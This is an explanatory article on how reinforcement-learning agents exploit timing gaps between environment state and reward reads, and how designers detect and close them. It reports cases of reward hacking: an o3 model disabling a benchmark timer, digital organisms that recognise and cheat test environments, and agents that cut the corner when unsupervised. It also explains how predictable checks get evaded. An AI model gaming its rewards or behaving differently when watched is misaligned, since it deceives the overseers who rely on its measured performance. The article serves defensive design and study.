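# How learning agents exploit timing gaps between environment state and reward, and how designers find and close them

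## What a timing gap is and why agents find it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator, or a computer with files and a browser. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is the part of the environment's state that the designer has exposed to it, and picks an action using a rule called the policy. A scoring program then returns a number, the reward, but the agent is not told which action was right. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run.

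A timing gap is the interval between the moment a reward is meant to apply to and the moment the scoring program reads its inputs. The program may read them when the simulator finishes a step, when a timer stops, or a few seconds after the agent's last click. Designers often don't write down which moment they intend. If the two moments differ, the agent can earn reward for a state that never held, no longer holds, or came about outside the measured time.

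Timing gaps are one route to reward hacking, which means raising the computed reward (the number the program returns) without achieving what the designer intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected total under one and lowers it under the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J is the expected total. The paper's example is a household robot whose reward counts only the attic, while its owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the robot's reward and the owner's, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 under the robot's and 2 under the owner's.

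Using a strict definition of hackability, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ in more than trivial ways are always hackable over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. Practically every scoring program is therefore hackable in theory, so an auditor learns little from knowing that a particular one is. The auditor needs to know which exploits are available and whether a learning agent will find them.

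Let s(t) be the state of the environment at time t and f the scoring formula. The intended reward is f(s(t)). When there is a timing gap, the program instead computes f(s(t + d)) if it reads the state late, or f(s(t − d)) if it reads the state early or uses an old copy. If nothing relevant can change within the interval d, the computed reward equals the intended one. An agent can exploit the gap only if the state changes during that interval and the agent's actions influence the change or when it happens.

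A timing gap is different from a delayed reward. A chess program that learns of its win forty moves after the decisive one still receives the correct reward for the game. A timing gap also differs from the delays that control engineers worry about, where the agent sees or acts late. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that longer delays of this kind lower the maximum total reward the agent can reach, whereas a timing gap can push the computed total above anything the agent would earn by behaving as intended.

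### The counterfactual test

A designer can test whether a behaviour is a timing exploit by recomputing the reward from the record of the run, with the same actions and the same formula, but using the state at the intended moment. If the agent's extra reward disappears, the behaviour is a timing exploit. Otherwise, the problem has another cause, and changing when the state is read will not fix it.

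The best-known case of reward hacking is not a timing exploit by this test, though it looks like one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way.

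The fault in that game was what it awarded points for, although timing features throughout the description. The game counted every hit correctly when it happened, so reading the state at exactly the intended instant would not change the score. A simplified version of the game has the same fault. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a boat race on a small grid, where a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Nothing has to reappear, so timing doesn't matter, and stepping back and forth on one arrow tile still earns as much as sailing laps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the same grid to language models as text, and GPT-5-mini ended one run moving back and forth between two cells.

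A wrong reward formula fails the test for the same reason. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a stacking task in which a robot arm earned reward for the height of a red block's bottom face. The designers wanted the arm to put the red block on top of a blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead. The bottom face was high at that moment and still high a minute later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a StarCraft II benchmark in which agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents let the shields recover and then shot them down again. They timed their attacks, but the damage was real and the game recorded it on time.

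Editing the scorer's clock is harder to classify. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 model disabling the call that makes a benchmark's timer wait for the graphics processor. Any speed gained this way would disappear if the clock were accurate, so disabling the call passes the test for a timing gap. The same program also copies the answer that the scorer has already computed, which fails the test because it would look fast on any clock. But the agent opened the gap in the clock itself, rather than finding one the designer had left. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reserve the word tampering for improper influence on the reward process itself, so editing the clock is tampering that opens a timing gap. The repair is to put the clock out of the agent's reach and then read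 it at the right moment.

### Four forms

In a stale read, the scoring program uses a value that was true earlier but hasn't been refreshed since. For example, an agent can earn full marks for file contents it has already deleted if the scoring program reads a cached copy. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the agent acts on an old copy.

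If the timer stops before the work has finished, the measured time leaves out part of the work. The evaluator checks the output later, when it is complete and correct, so the program passes and appears faster than it is. During the training of *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system that learns to write fast code for graphics processors, 82 of 250 generated programs exploited a loophole of this kind, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold.

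Security engineers have long called a change after the check "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) define it as a race condition in which a system checks a condition and assumes it is still true, but the condition changes before the system acts. They study agents as the victims, with an outside party altering a file between two of the agent's steps. In training, by contrast, the scoring program does the checking and the agent alters the state. This form differs from a stale read because the reading was accurate when the program made it.

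In the last form, a state is scored before it has settled. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hopping robot that could observe the time remaining. It learned to throw itself forward as the limit approached, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

That dive is good play if the task is to cover as much ground as possible before the limit, but it is an exploit if the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping, because the final reading rewards a posture that is about to collapse. The counterfactual test gives no answer until someone has specified which moment the reward is meant to measure.

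### A valve and its checks

Suppose an agent controls a valve for 100 steps and loses 1 point for each step it holds the valve closed. The designer wants the valve closed throughout and would be willing to give 2 points for every closed step. To limit the number of readings, though, the program checks the valve only every tenth step and gives 20 points if it is closed. Ten rewards of 20 add up to the same 200 points as a hundred rewards of 2, but the two schemes are equivalent only if the valve does not move between readings.

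| How the program reads the valve | Hold closed on all 100 steps | Close only on steps 10, 20, … 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth step, paying 20 | 200 − 100 = 100 | 200 − 10 = 190 |
| Every step, paying 2 (the intended reward) | 200 − 100 = 100 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Each step with probability 1/10, unannounced, paying 20 | 100 on average | 10 on average |

When the valve is read only at every tenth step, an agent that closes it just for the readings earns 190, while one that holds it closed throughout earns 100. If the valve is instead read at every step, as in the counterfactual test, the first agent's actions earn 10. The extra reward disappears, so this is a timing exploit. The designer infers the valve's state at step 14 from the readings at steps 10 and 20 (t − 4 and t + 6), but the valve was open at step 14. This is a change after the check, one of the four forms, and it happens ten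 times in one run.

The pair of policies also meets the definition of Skalse and colleagues, since switching from holding the valve to closing it on cue raises the computed total from 100 to 190 and lowers the intended one from 100 to 10. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking as earning less true reward than a base policy, so the classification depends on which base policy is used. Closing on cue is hacking if the base policy holds the valve, but it is an improvement if the base policy never touches the valve and earns 0.

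### Why trial and error is enough

The agent can learn this without any concept of a check. If an agent holds the valve closed on all 100 steps and random variation opens it once, at step 3, the total rises from 100 to 101. The training algorithm then makes opening at step 3 a little more likely. If variation opens the valve at step 10 instead, the total drops by 19, and the algorithm makes that less likely. Opening the valve on any of the 90 unchecked steps adds 1 point regardless of what happens on the others, so the total can rise from 100 to 190 with no dip where a learner could get stuck. An exploit that earned reward only after a dozen coordinated actions would be much harder to find by chance.

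Everitt and colleagues describe this with a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, "competence often precedes comprehension". METR makes a similar point about the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of boats or races and so could not have known that it was hacking anything. Modern language models, by contrast, understand fairly well what their designers intend. They can reach the same exploit by reasoning, but they can also reach it without reasoning.

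The learner needs some way to tell step 10 from step 3. Without one, closing the valve looks equally good at every step, worth 20 × 1/10 − 1 = 1 on average, and the best available policy is to hold it. Pardo and colleagues demonstrate this with the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay put for no reward, or jump once for 1 point into a trap where it loses 1 point on every later step. The best policy is to jump on the final step, which an agent that observes the remaining time can learn to do, unlike one with no sense of time.

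Hiding the step counter may not close the gap, because agents can find other ways to track time. Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Chronocooked*, trained agents to fetch soup from an oven with an invisible timer, rewarding only delivery and giving no cue of elapsed time. Agents with recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, still learned the interval, while those without memory showed only limited ability to do so. Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that a network with no memory learned to reproduce intervals of up to about 1.7 seconds, less accurately than a recurrent one but well enough to earn reward. It moved its gaze along a fixed path across the screen and in effect used its position on that path to track elapsed time.

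Random checks work better than hidden clocks because the agent can't predict when a check will come. If the program checks each step with probability 1/10, unannounced, and gives 20 for each successful check, any step with the valve closed earns an average of 2 and loses 1. The best policy is then to hold the valve closed throughout, and the bottom row of the table matches the intended reward exactly. The checks can be rarer, since holding the valve closed still earns more than it loses as long as the probability stays above 1/20.

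This result depends on the checks being unannounced. If the agent can see a check coming before it acts, it can close the valve for those steps alone, about ten per run at a profit of 19 each, which brings back the 190. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections as a remedy, and they also built an environment where the agent can see whether it is supervised. In their absent-supervisor grid, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that deducts 30 points if a supervisor is present, which is the case in half the episodes. Çağatan and Zhao found that language models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points by the visible reward and 13.39 by a hidden score that deducts the 30 points every time the tile is crossed. Escaping a 30-point penalty in half the episodes should produce that difference of roughly 15. A model that crossed only when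 unsupervised would show the same difference, so distinguishing the two behaviours requires examining individual episodes.

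## Mapping when state, observation and reward are read

A designer can find many timing gaps before training starts by writing down the order of events in one step. Five moments matter: when the agent's action takes effect, when the state updates, when the environment captures the observation, when the scoring program reads its inputs, and when the episode may end or reset. In working environments, the gaps between these moments range from a hundredth of a second to as long as a language model takes to generate a response, although textbook diagrams treat all five as a single instant.

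### Inside a single step

Most simulators advance in smaller steps than the agent does. A physics engine becomes unstable if its steps are too long, so it runs several short ones, called substeps, for each action. Video-game environments similarly use frame skipping, which repeats the agent's action for a fixed number of frames. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's widely used library of training environments, includes *Pusher*, a benchmark where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a goal. Its engine runs five physics steps of 0.01 seconds per action, so the agent makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. A scoring program that reads the state only at those decisions would miss a cylinder that crossed the goal and rolled off in between.

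*dm_control* (2020) describes the full order of operations for a library of robotics tasks that runs on the same physics engine, MuJoCo. The program turns the action into motor commands and runs the substeps. The designer's own code can run after each substep, so a task can detect a brief event such as a button press. After the last substep, the program runs any end-of-step code, captures the final observation, and only then computes the reward and discount and checks whether the episode is over.

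If the end-of-step code moves the target as soon as the robot reaches it, a reward computed afterwards measures the distance to the new target, so the robot loses credit for arriving. *dm_control* recommends computing the reward, discount and termination together in the end-of-step code and saving them, because the three usually depend on each other. This also means all three use the state from the same moment, provided the designer computes them before moving anything.

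A single observation can contain values from different moments. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes benchmark tasks in which positions and velocities belong to the current state, while touch readings belong to the transition that led to it. A reward for "hand on the button and pressing" could therefore combine the hand's current position with a force from the preceding transition.

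Pusher had an error of this kind until version 5. It computed its distance rewards from the state before each physics step instead of the state after it, so a 100-step episode scored states 0 to 99 instead of states 1 to 100. Nearly everything the arm did still counted, one step late, but the distance rewards never included the result of the last action. Pusher also subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques from the reward. With seven joints and torques of up to 2, the largest penalty per action is 0.1 × 7 × 4 = 2.8 points. An agent that knew the last step was coming could therefore avoid a penalty of at most 2.8 points by applying no torque, but the standard observation doesn't include the time step. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists a related fix, to reported positions that lagged one physics step behind.

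### Environments that keep running

In most training, the environment does not change while the agent chooses an action. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this turn-based interaction and contrast it with real-time interaction, where the state keeps changing while the agent decides. Interaction with a robot or a live web page is always real-time.

The five moments can be far apart, as in OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform that let an agent operate games and websites through a remote desktop. The pixels travelled over the remote-desktop connection, while the reward came over a separate network channel. For many browser games, a neural network running beside the game read the score off the screen and sent it over that second channel. According to the documentation, a client on the agent's side queued the rewards, and the game continued whether or not the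 agent asked for another step, so the agent could not take "thinking breaks". A call to reset the environment returned immediately, before any valid observation existed.

The picture and the reward returned by one step therefore didn't have to describe the same moment. Over the public internet, OpenAI measured an average reaction time of 150 milliseconds: 110 for the observation to arrive, 10 to choose an action and 30 for the action to take effect. Agents could still learn, and after an hour of training one scored +17 out of 21 at Pong running at four times normal speed. Human players scored −11 at that speed. Each step also returned latency data and counts of reward messages, which an auditor would need to match the pictures with the rewards.

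Language models have brought the problem back because they take so long to act. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of interaction as program loops. In the ordinary loop, the environment waits for the model's action, however long it reasons. In the real-time loop, the environment advances after the model generates a fixed number of tokens, whether or not an action is ready. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger and Snake. A version trained only in environments that wait lost at least 97 percent of its reward under high time pressure.

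Part of the trouble is the "stale state problem", in which the model keeps reasoning about a board that has since changed. The repairs were to train on real-time runs, to insert each new observation into the model's context while it is still reasoning, and to shorten the interval between game steps gradually over training. On the Snake tasks used in training, with the game advancing every 50 tokens, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 with real-time runs, to 0.60 with the mid-reasoning observations, and to 0.85 with the gradual schedule. At a slower pace of 200 tokens per step, the new observations helped much more, raising the score from 0.56 to 0.94.

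Wen, Ye and colleagues had already built a set of such games in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025). The same weakness appears in office-style tasks. On *Gaia2* (2026), a Meta benchmark whose environment changes independently of the agent, GPT-5 had the best overall score at 42 percent but failed on the time-sensitive tasks.

The choice of clock matters when drawing a timeline. If the environment runs on wall-clock time, the same model responds more slowly and scores worse when the server is busy. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) avoids this by converting generated tokens into environment time at a fixed rate. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark built on shooter games, runs the environment and each agent in separate threads and gives every observation a version number. Recording that number beside each action would let an auditor see which state the agent was responding to.

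### What a constant delay costs

Control theorists have studied delayed observations and actions for decades, and their results help show which delays a designer can leave alone. Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, meaning the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. If an agent sees the state from d steps ago, its observation doesn't have this property, because the environment may have changed in many ways since then.

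Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, proved that a process with delays can be turned into one without, differing only in the number of states. The construction adds the agent's recent actions to what it last saw:

x(t) = (s(t − d), a(t − d), …, a(t − 1))

The last seen state and the d actions taken since then determine the probability of each state the environment could now be in, which restores the Markov property. An ordinary learning algorithm can then run on x(t) and still find the best policy available under the delay.

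Augmentation enlarges the state space. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 3 steps, there are 100 × 4³ = 6,400 augmented states. A delay of 5 steps gives 102,400. An agent that has to learn about each augmented state separately needs far more experience than it would without the delay.

This growth isn't always necessary. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, merge augmented states that imply the same beliefs about the current state. If the environment has no randomness, the last seen state and the actions since then determine the current state, so the 6,400 augmented states merge into at most 100. With randomness the merging is only approximate, though they bound the resulting loss. They also assume that each reward arrives with its delayed state. Otherwise the agent could use an early reward to infer something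 about a state it has not yet seen.

Ramstedt and Pal show that their real-time setting is equivalent to a constant delay of one step. The agent needs to know both the state and the action that it has chosen but that has not yet taken effect. With the example's 100 states and 4 actions, that makes 400 combinations. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, did worse when they moved it from turn-based to real-time versions of the same tasks. They attribute this to the algorithm needing two updates instead of one to learn the effect of an action.

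Delays outside the laboratory also vary. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) notes that most earlier methods assume a constant delay, and that policies using only the latest observation get worse quickly as delays grow. MuJoCo 3.5.0, released in February 2026, added delays for sensors and motors, so designers can now reproduce such lags in training without writing their own code.

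Late rewards are the mildest case. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht's result relies on the observation that a process can collect a cost after the stage that caused it, if the cost is discounted correctly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives three steps late keeps its discounted value if the program multiplies it by 1/0.99³, or about 1.03.

### Resets and time limits

Training programs usually run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy when its episode ends. The step that ends an episode could then return either the last observation of the old episode or the first observation of the new one. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes the three ways Gymnasium can handle this.

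In same-step mode, the environment resets within the same call that ends the episode. The call returns the new episode's first observation in the usual place and puts the old episode's last observation in a side record under the name "final_obs". This is convenient for training but can produce wrong scores. Suppose a scoring program uses the observation in the usual place to judge whether a robot ended the episode upright. If the robot falls, the environment resets, and the program reads the first observation of the next episode, in which the robot is standing.

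In next-step mode, Gymnasium's default, the step that ends an episode returns that episode's last observation. The next call ignores the agent's action and returns the first observation of a new episode. If a training program stores this as an ordinary step, the agent learns that some action turned a fallen robot into a standing one. *The Value of Autoresetting*, by the Gymnasium developer pseudo-rnd-thoughts, advises masking this step out of the training loss at every episode boundary. The third mode has no automatic resets, so the designer's code must handle them. Towers warns that training code has to be written for a particular mode because the modes differ in the number of calls per episode.

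Time limits cause a less obvious error. Most algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each state, and they update the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, which is known as bootstrapping. The next estimate should be zero when the task really ends, because no reward follows, but not when a time limit interrupts a task that would have continued. For example, a robot that would earn 1 point per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a discounted future reward of 100 points. The correct target at the last step before the cut-off is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a program that treats the cut-off as a real ending uses 1.

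For years this error was easy to make, because Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned the same flag, "done", whether an episode had really ended or had been cut off. In July 2022, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on a popular algorithm got the distinction right. Gym then split the flag into "terminated" for real endings and "truncated" for cut-offs.

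Pardo and colleagues, whose diving robot appears in the previous section, recommend letting the agent observe the time remaining if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is only a convenience of training, they recommend that the algorithm keep bootstrapping past it. With this second repair, the same hopping robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. The repair also removes the reason to dive, because a robot about to fall has little future reward to add to its target.

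### Which gaps an agent can exploit

The delays in the theory above only slow learning or lower the reward. An exploit needs a scoring program that reads a different state from the intended one, and even then it pays only under three conditions:

- The agent can change the state between the moments the program reads.
- It can predict the read.
- Keeping the intended state throughout costs it something, whether in reward, in effort or in other opportunities.

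If any one of these conditions is missing, the agent has no reason to use the exploit. If it can't change the relevant state between readings, it can't satisfy one reading and then do something else before the next. If it can't predict when the state will be read, it has to keep the state ready all the time, as with the valve under unannounced checks. And if keeping the intended state has no downside for the agent, it gains nothing by leaving that state, although it may have no reason to stay there either.

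Pardo and colleagues also trained their hopping robot without the remaining time in its observation, and that version did not learn to dive. This makes the experiment close to a controlled test of prediction. However, removing the remaining time also made training unstable when the discount factor was high, and that instability alone might explain why the robot did not learn to dive.

Pusher's old reward doesn't meet the other two conditions either, in addition to failing on prediction. Every state except the last was still scored, so the arm had almost no chance to misbehave without being scored on it, and it could save at most 2.8 points. Late rewards in Universe are harmless in games where points stay on the screen until the program reads them, because the agent can't gain by doing anything in the meantime.

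The scorer that reads a freshly reset robot is much worse because it meets all three conditions. The agent can end the episode by falling, a reset reliably follows, and staying upright is the hard part of the task. A designer who finds a gap like this on a timeline should fix it before training.

If the scoring program reads a stale cached copy, the agent needs to predict only what the read will return, not when it will happen, because any read returns the old value.

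### A filled-in timeline

*dm_control* includes a tutorial task that is small enough to map completely. A four-legged creature has to press a button on the floor with a force between 5 and 10 units. Each action lasts 25 substeps, and the reward is the fraction of those substeps in which the force is in that range.

| Moment | What happens | Which state it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Action takes effect | The program sets the motor commands before the first substep | Holds for all 25 substeps |
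| State updates | The physics engine advances 25 times | Each substep in turn |
| Reward inputs are read | After each substep, the button reads its force sensor and adds 1 to a counter if the force is right | Each substep in turn |
| Observation is captured | The program averages 25 force readings, and reads the joint angles and the button's position once | The whole step for force, its end for the rest |
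| Reward is computed | The program divides the counter by 25 | Every substep since the episode began |
| Episode may end or reset | The tutorial sets no end condition and no time limit | None |

The fifth row contains an error. In the tutorial's printed code, the counter resets to zero only when a new episode starts, so every reward includes all the pressing from earlier steps. If the reward is meant to cover only the current step, this is a stale read. The reward can also exceed 1, although the stated range for *dm_control* tasks is 0 to 1. Adding a limit of 100 steps shows how large the stale read is.

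| Behaviour | Total if the counter clears every step | Total from the printed code |
|---|---|---|
| Press correctly during step 1, then walk away | 1 | 100 |
| Press correctly during the last 13 steps | 13 | 91 |
| Press correctly during all 100 steps | 100 | 5,050 |

The printed code gives a higher score to a creature that presses the button for one step and leaves than to one that holds it for thirteen steps. Pressing throughout is still the best policy, because the program checks the force after every substep, leaving no unchecked interval in which to let go, and each extra moment of pressing raises the total. The error would distort a comparison between two half-trained agents more than it would affect a fully trained one. Setting the counter to zero before the first substep of every action fixes it.

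The fourth row has a smaller mismatch. A creature that alternates between forces of 0 and 15 shows an average of about 7.5, well within the target range, yet receives no reward. The mismatch can't raise the creature's reward, but it can mislead an agent, or a person reading the logs, about why the reward is zero.

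## Documented cases in games and physics simulators

Three collections contain the best-known cases of agents gaming a score in games and physics simulators. Together they have 120 entries, covering roughly 100 distinct cases. Three of these cases pass the counterfactual test for a timing exploit, and a fourth probably does. Many others involve pauses, clocks or time steps, but the agent would keep its extra reward even if the program read the state at the right moment.

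### Where the cases come from

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, merged several older lists into a public list of 30 specification gaming examples. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and Krakovna checks that it fits the definition and tidies the description. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020, and an April 2024 copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62. Most entries are a sentence or two with a link to the original source, which may be a journal paper, a video or a forum comment.

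*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score candidate designs with a fitness function, which plays the role of the reward, and copy the best ones with random changes. The organisers wrote to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, with the submitters as co-authors. Some of the 32 stories don't involve exploits; one describes an evolved table that someone built and used for nearly two decades.

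In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues extended the idea to the rest of machine learning. They asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe. They also wrote directly to researchers who had told them such stories before. Of their 26 accounts, 16 are new and 10 come from interviews, papers and posts. They mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

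For all three collections, people sent in what had surprised them and the editors kept the best stories, so the collections show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it does. They also overlap, as fourteen entries on Krakovna's list cite Lehman and colleagues, and six of the 26 later accounts were already on that list.

### Cases that pass the test

The clearest case involves digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To study how they evolve to withstand harmful mutations, Charles Ofria of Michigan State University had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system stopped to test the new organism on its own, away from the rest of the population, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent did.

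Lehman and colleagues describe a system that measured how fast digital organisms replicated in a separate test environment and deleted those that replicated too fast. Replication rates in the main population held steady at first but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. If the system had measured replication in the main population, it would have deleted these organisms and removed their advantage, so the case counts as exploiting a timing gap. The organisms' behaviour changed after the check, although they recognised the test by its inputs and not by a clock.

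Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms began to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs such a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passes, it can replicate faster from then on.

Unannounced checks solved the valve example in the first section because the program gave a separate reward for each check. Ofria's system, however, checked each mutant only once and let it stay if it passed. Ten independent tests would cut the half-time performer's chance of passing to about 1 in 1,000, but an organism that performed the task 5 percent of the time would still have about a 60 percent chance of passing all ten. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the population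 itself and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims bred simulated bodies that could walk, swim and jump. The walking score was the average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, starting from the first instant. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Sims then let each simulation run for a while before scoring began, so that these falls happened before they could count.

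That repair changed when the program measured the motion, but not the speed formula. The case therefore counts as a timing exploit, provided the designer wanted steady walking and not the greatest distance from a standing start. The exploit happened at the start of the episode, whereas the hopping robot dived at the end.

Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for fast gaits for a six-legged robot, one for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. For zero contact on all six feet, which they had assumed was impossible, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the requirement only because the scoring excluded the first few tenths of a second. The team had excluded that period on purpose to measure the settled gait, so this isn't an exploit.

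The third case, from Krakovna's list, is a stale read. An agent called R2D3, which learned partly from demonstrations, had to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. A bug let the agent keep the sensor active with nothing touching it, after pressing an object against it in a precise way. A fresh reading of the contact would remove the reward. The demonstrators had stacked the blocks properly, so the agent did not copy the trick from them. The evidence is thin because the entry is only two sentences long and leaves out how anyone noticed the bug and whether they fixed it.

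The probable fourth case comes from Minecraft. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to imitate human players in online videos and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The agent acts 20 times a second and has to craft items through the same mouse-driven menus as a person. When a player clicks an item in the recipe book, the game fills a crafting grid with the ingredients. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent clicked an item and closed the menu before the grid had filled. The item then appeared in its inventory, although the agent had spent no materials and couldn't use the item. The reward function counted the item as obtained even though the game hadn't registered any crafting.

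This is a race condition between the menu closing and the grid filling. Whether it passes the test depends on how long the phantom item stays in the inventory, which the account doesn't include. If the item soon vanishes, the program scored the state before it settled, and checking the inventory a moment later would give no reward. If the item stays, waiting won't help, and the program should count crafting events instead.

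The researchers noticed the problem because the agent failed to learn even the steps leading up to a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools. Making a pickaxe requires a real crafting table, and the agent had only a phantom one. A version of the model trained on the first few minutes of human games did not use the exploit. According to the researchers, it already knew how to craft properly and so could reach the larger rewards for later items. For such an agent, the exploit gives a quick reward but lowers the total, which makes it unattractive even though the reward function still rewards it.

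### Errors inside the physics

Sims's swimming creatures exploited time in another way. The simulator used Euler's method, which takes the speeds and forces at the start of a step and applies them unchanged until the end of it. This can create energy from nothing. The textbook example is a mass on a frictionless spring, whose energy E should stay constant. If h is the length of a step and ω the rate of oscillation, Euler's method gives

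E(n + 1) = (1 + h²ω²) · E(n)

With hω = 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 percent over 100 steps. If the mass oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows 2.7-fold over the same 100 steps. Fast motion therefore gains energy from numerical error, and the creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming quotes the paper's warning that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

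Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem with soft robots made of cells. Their simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. Evolution then produced creatures with only a few cells. In one long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the physics engine then pushed them back out with a large force. The creatures vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size and adjusted the calculation of the step length.

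These cases depend on time steps but fail the counterfactual test, which changes only the moment at which the program reads the simulation. The creatures did cover the distance within the simulation, and the program measured it correctly. Shorter steps would remove the gain by changing what happens in the simulation. Reading the reward at a different moment would fix nothing, because the fault is in the physics engine.

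OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also found exploits that didn't depend on when the program checked the state. They played in two teams among movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall, where the seekers couldn't reach it. The seekers learned to stand on a box and surf on it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. In an earlier version without boundaries, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, until the designers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

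### Correct readings of the wrong thing

The first section described StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regenerate. Other agents in the same benchmark learned to run out of the area in which the training program could control them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought fairly well, winning real victories that the game recorded on time but the agents hadn't earned. The researchers saw the reward rising and thought training was going to plan until they watched the games. They then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

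A case from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, is harder to distinguish from a timing exploit. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels 4 and 9. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, far more than earlier methods, without leaving level 1. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so each monster's appearance changed randomly at every step. Often a monster beside the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted that as success.

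The program read the screen at the right moment, but what the screen showed was false. A second reading one step later would often have caught the trick, because the monster would probably have looked like something else by then. The fix is to check the monster's true identity.

Several shorter entries in the collections are about agents that stop a game or take advantage of a clock.

| Case | What the agent did | Why another reading time would not help |
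|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing | The paused game is never lost |
| Road Runner | Killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2 | The loss in level 2 never happens |
| A strategy game whose losers were more likely to be deleted | Crashed the game | There is no final result to read |
| An image classifier | Used timing to work out where images sat on the hard drive, which gave away their labels | The answers are correct whenever the program checks them |
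| GenProg, which evolves repairs to faulty software | Wrote programs that slept forever, under a limit on processor time | A sleeping program uses no processor time |

Pausing or crashing the game prevents the penalty from ever occurring, so measuring the reward at a different time in the same run will not recover it. A designer can instead remove the pause button or score an unfinished game as a loss.

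Krakovna's list includes a case that may or may not be a timing exploit. An agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge learned from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. The model gave a reward too early, for a move that seemed to lead to grabbing a key, and the agent made the move without getting the key. This is a timing exploit if the model would have withheld the reward after seeing the next few frames. If it would still have given the reward, the problem is the model itself.

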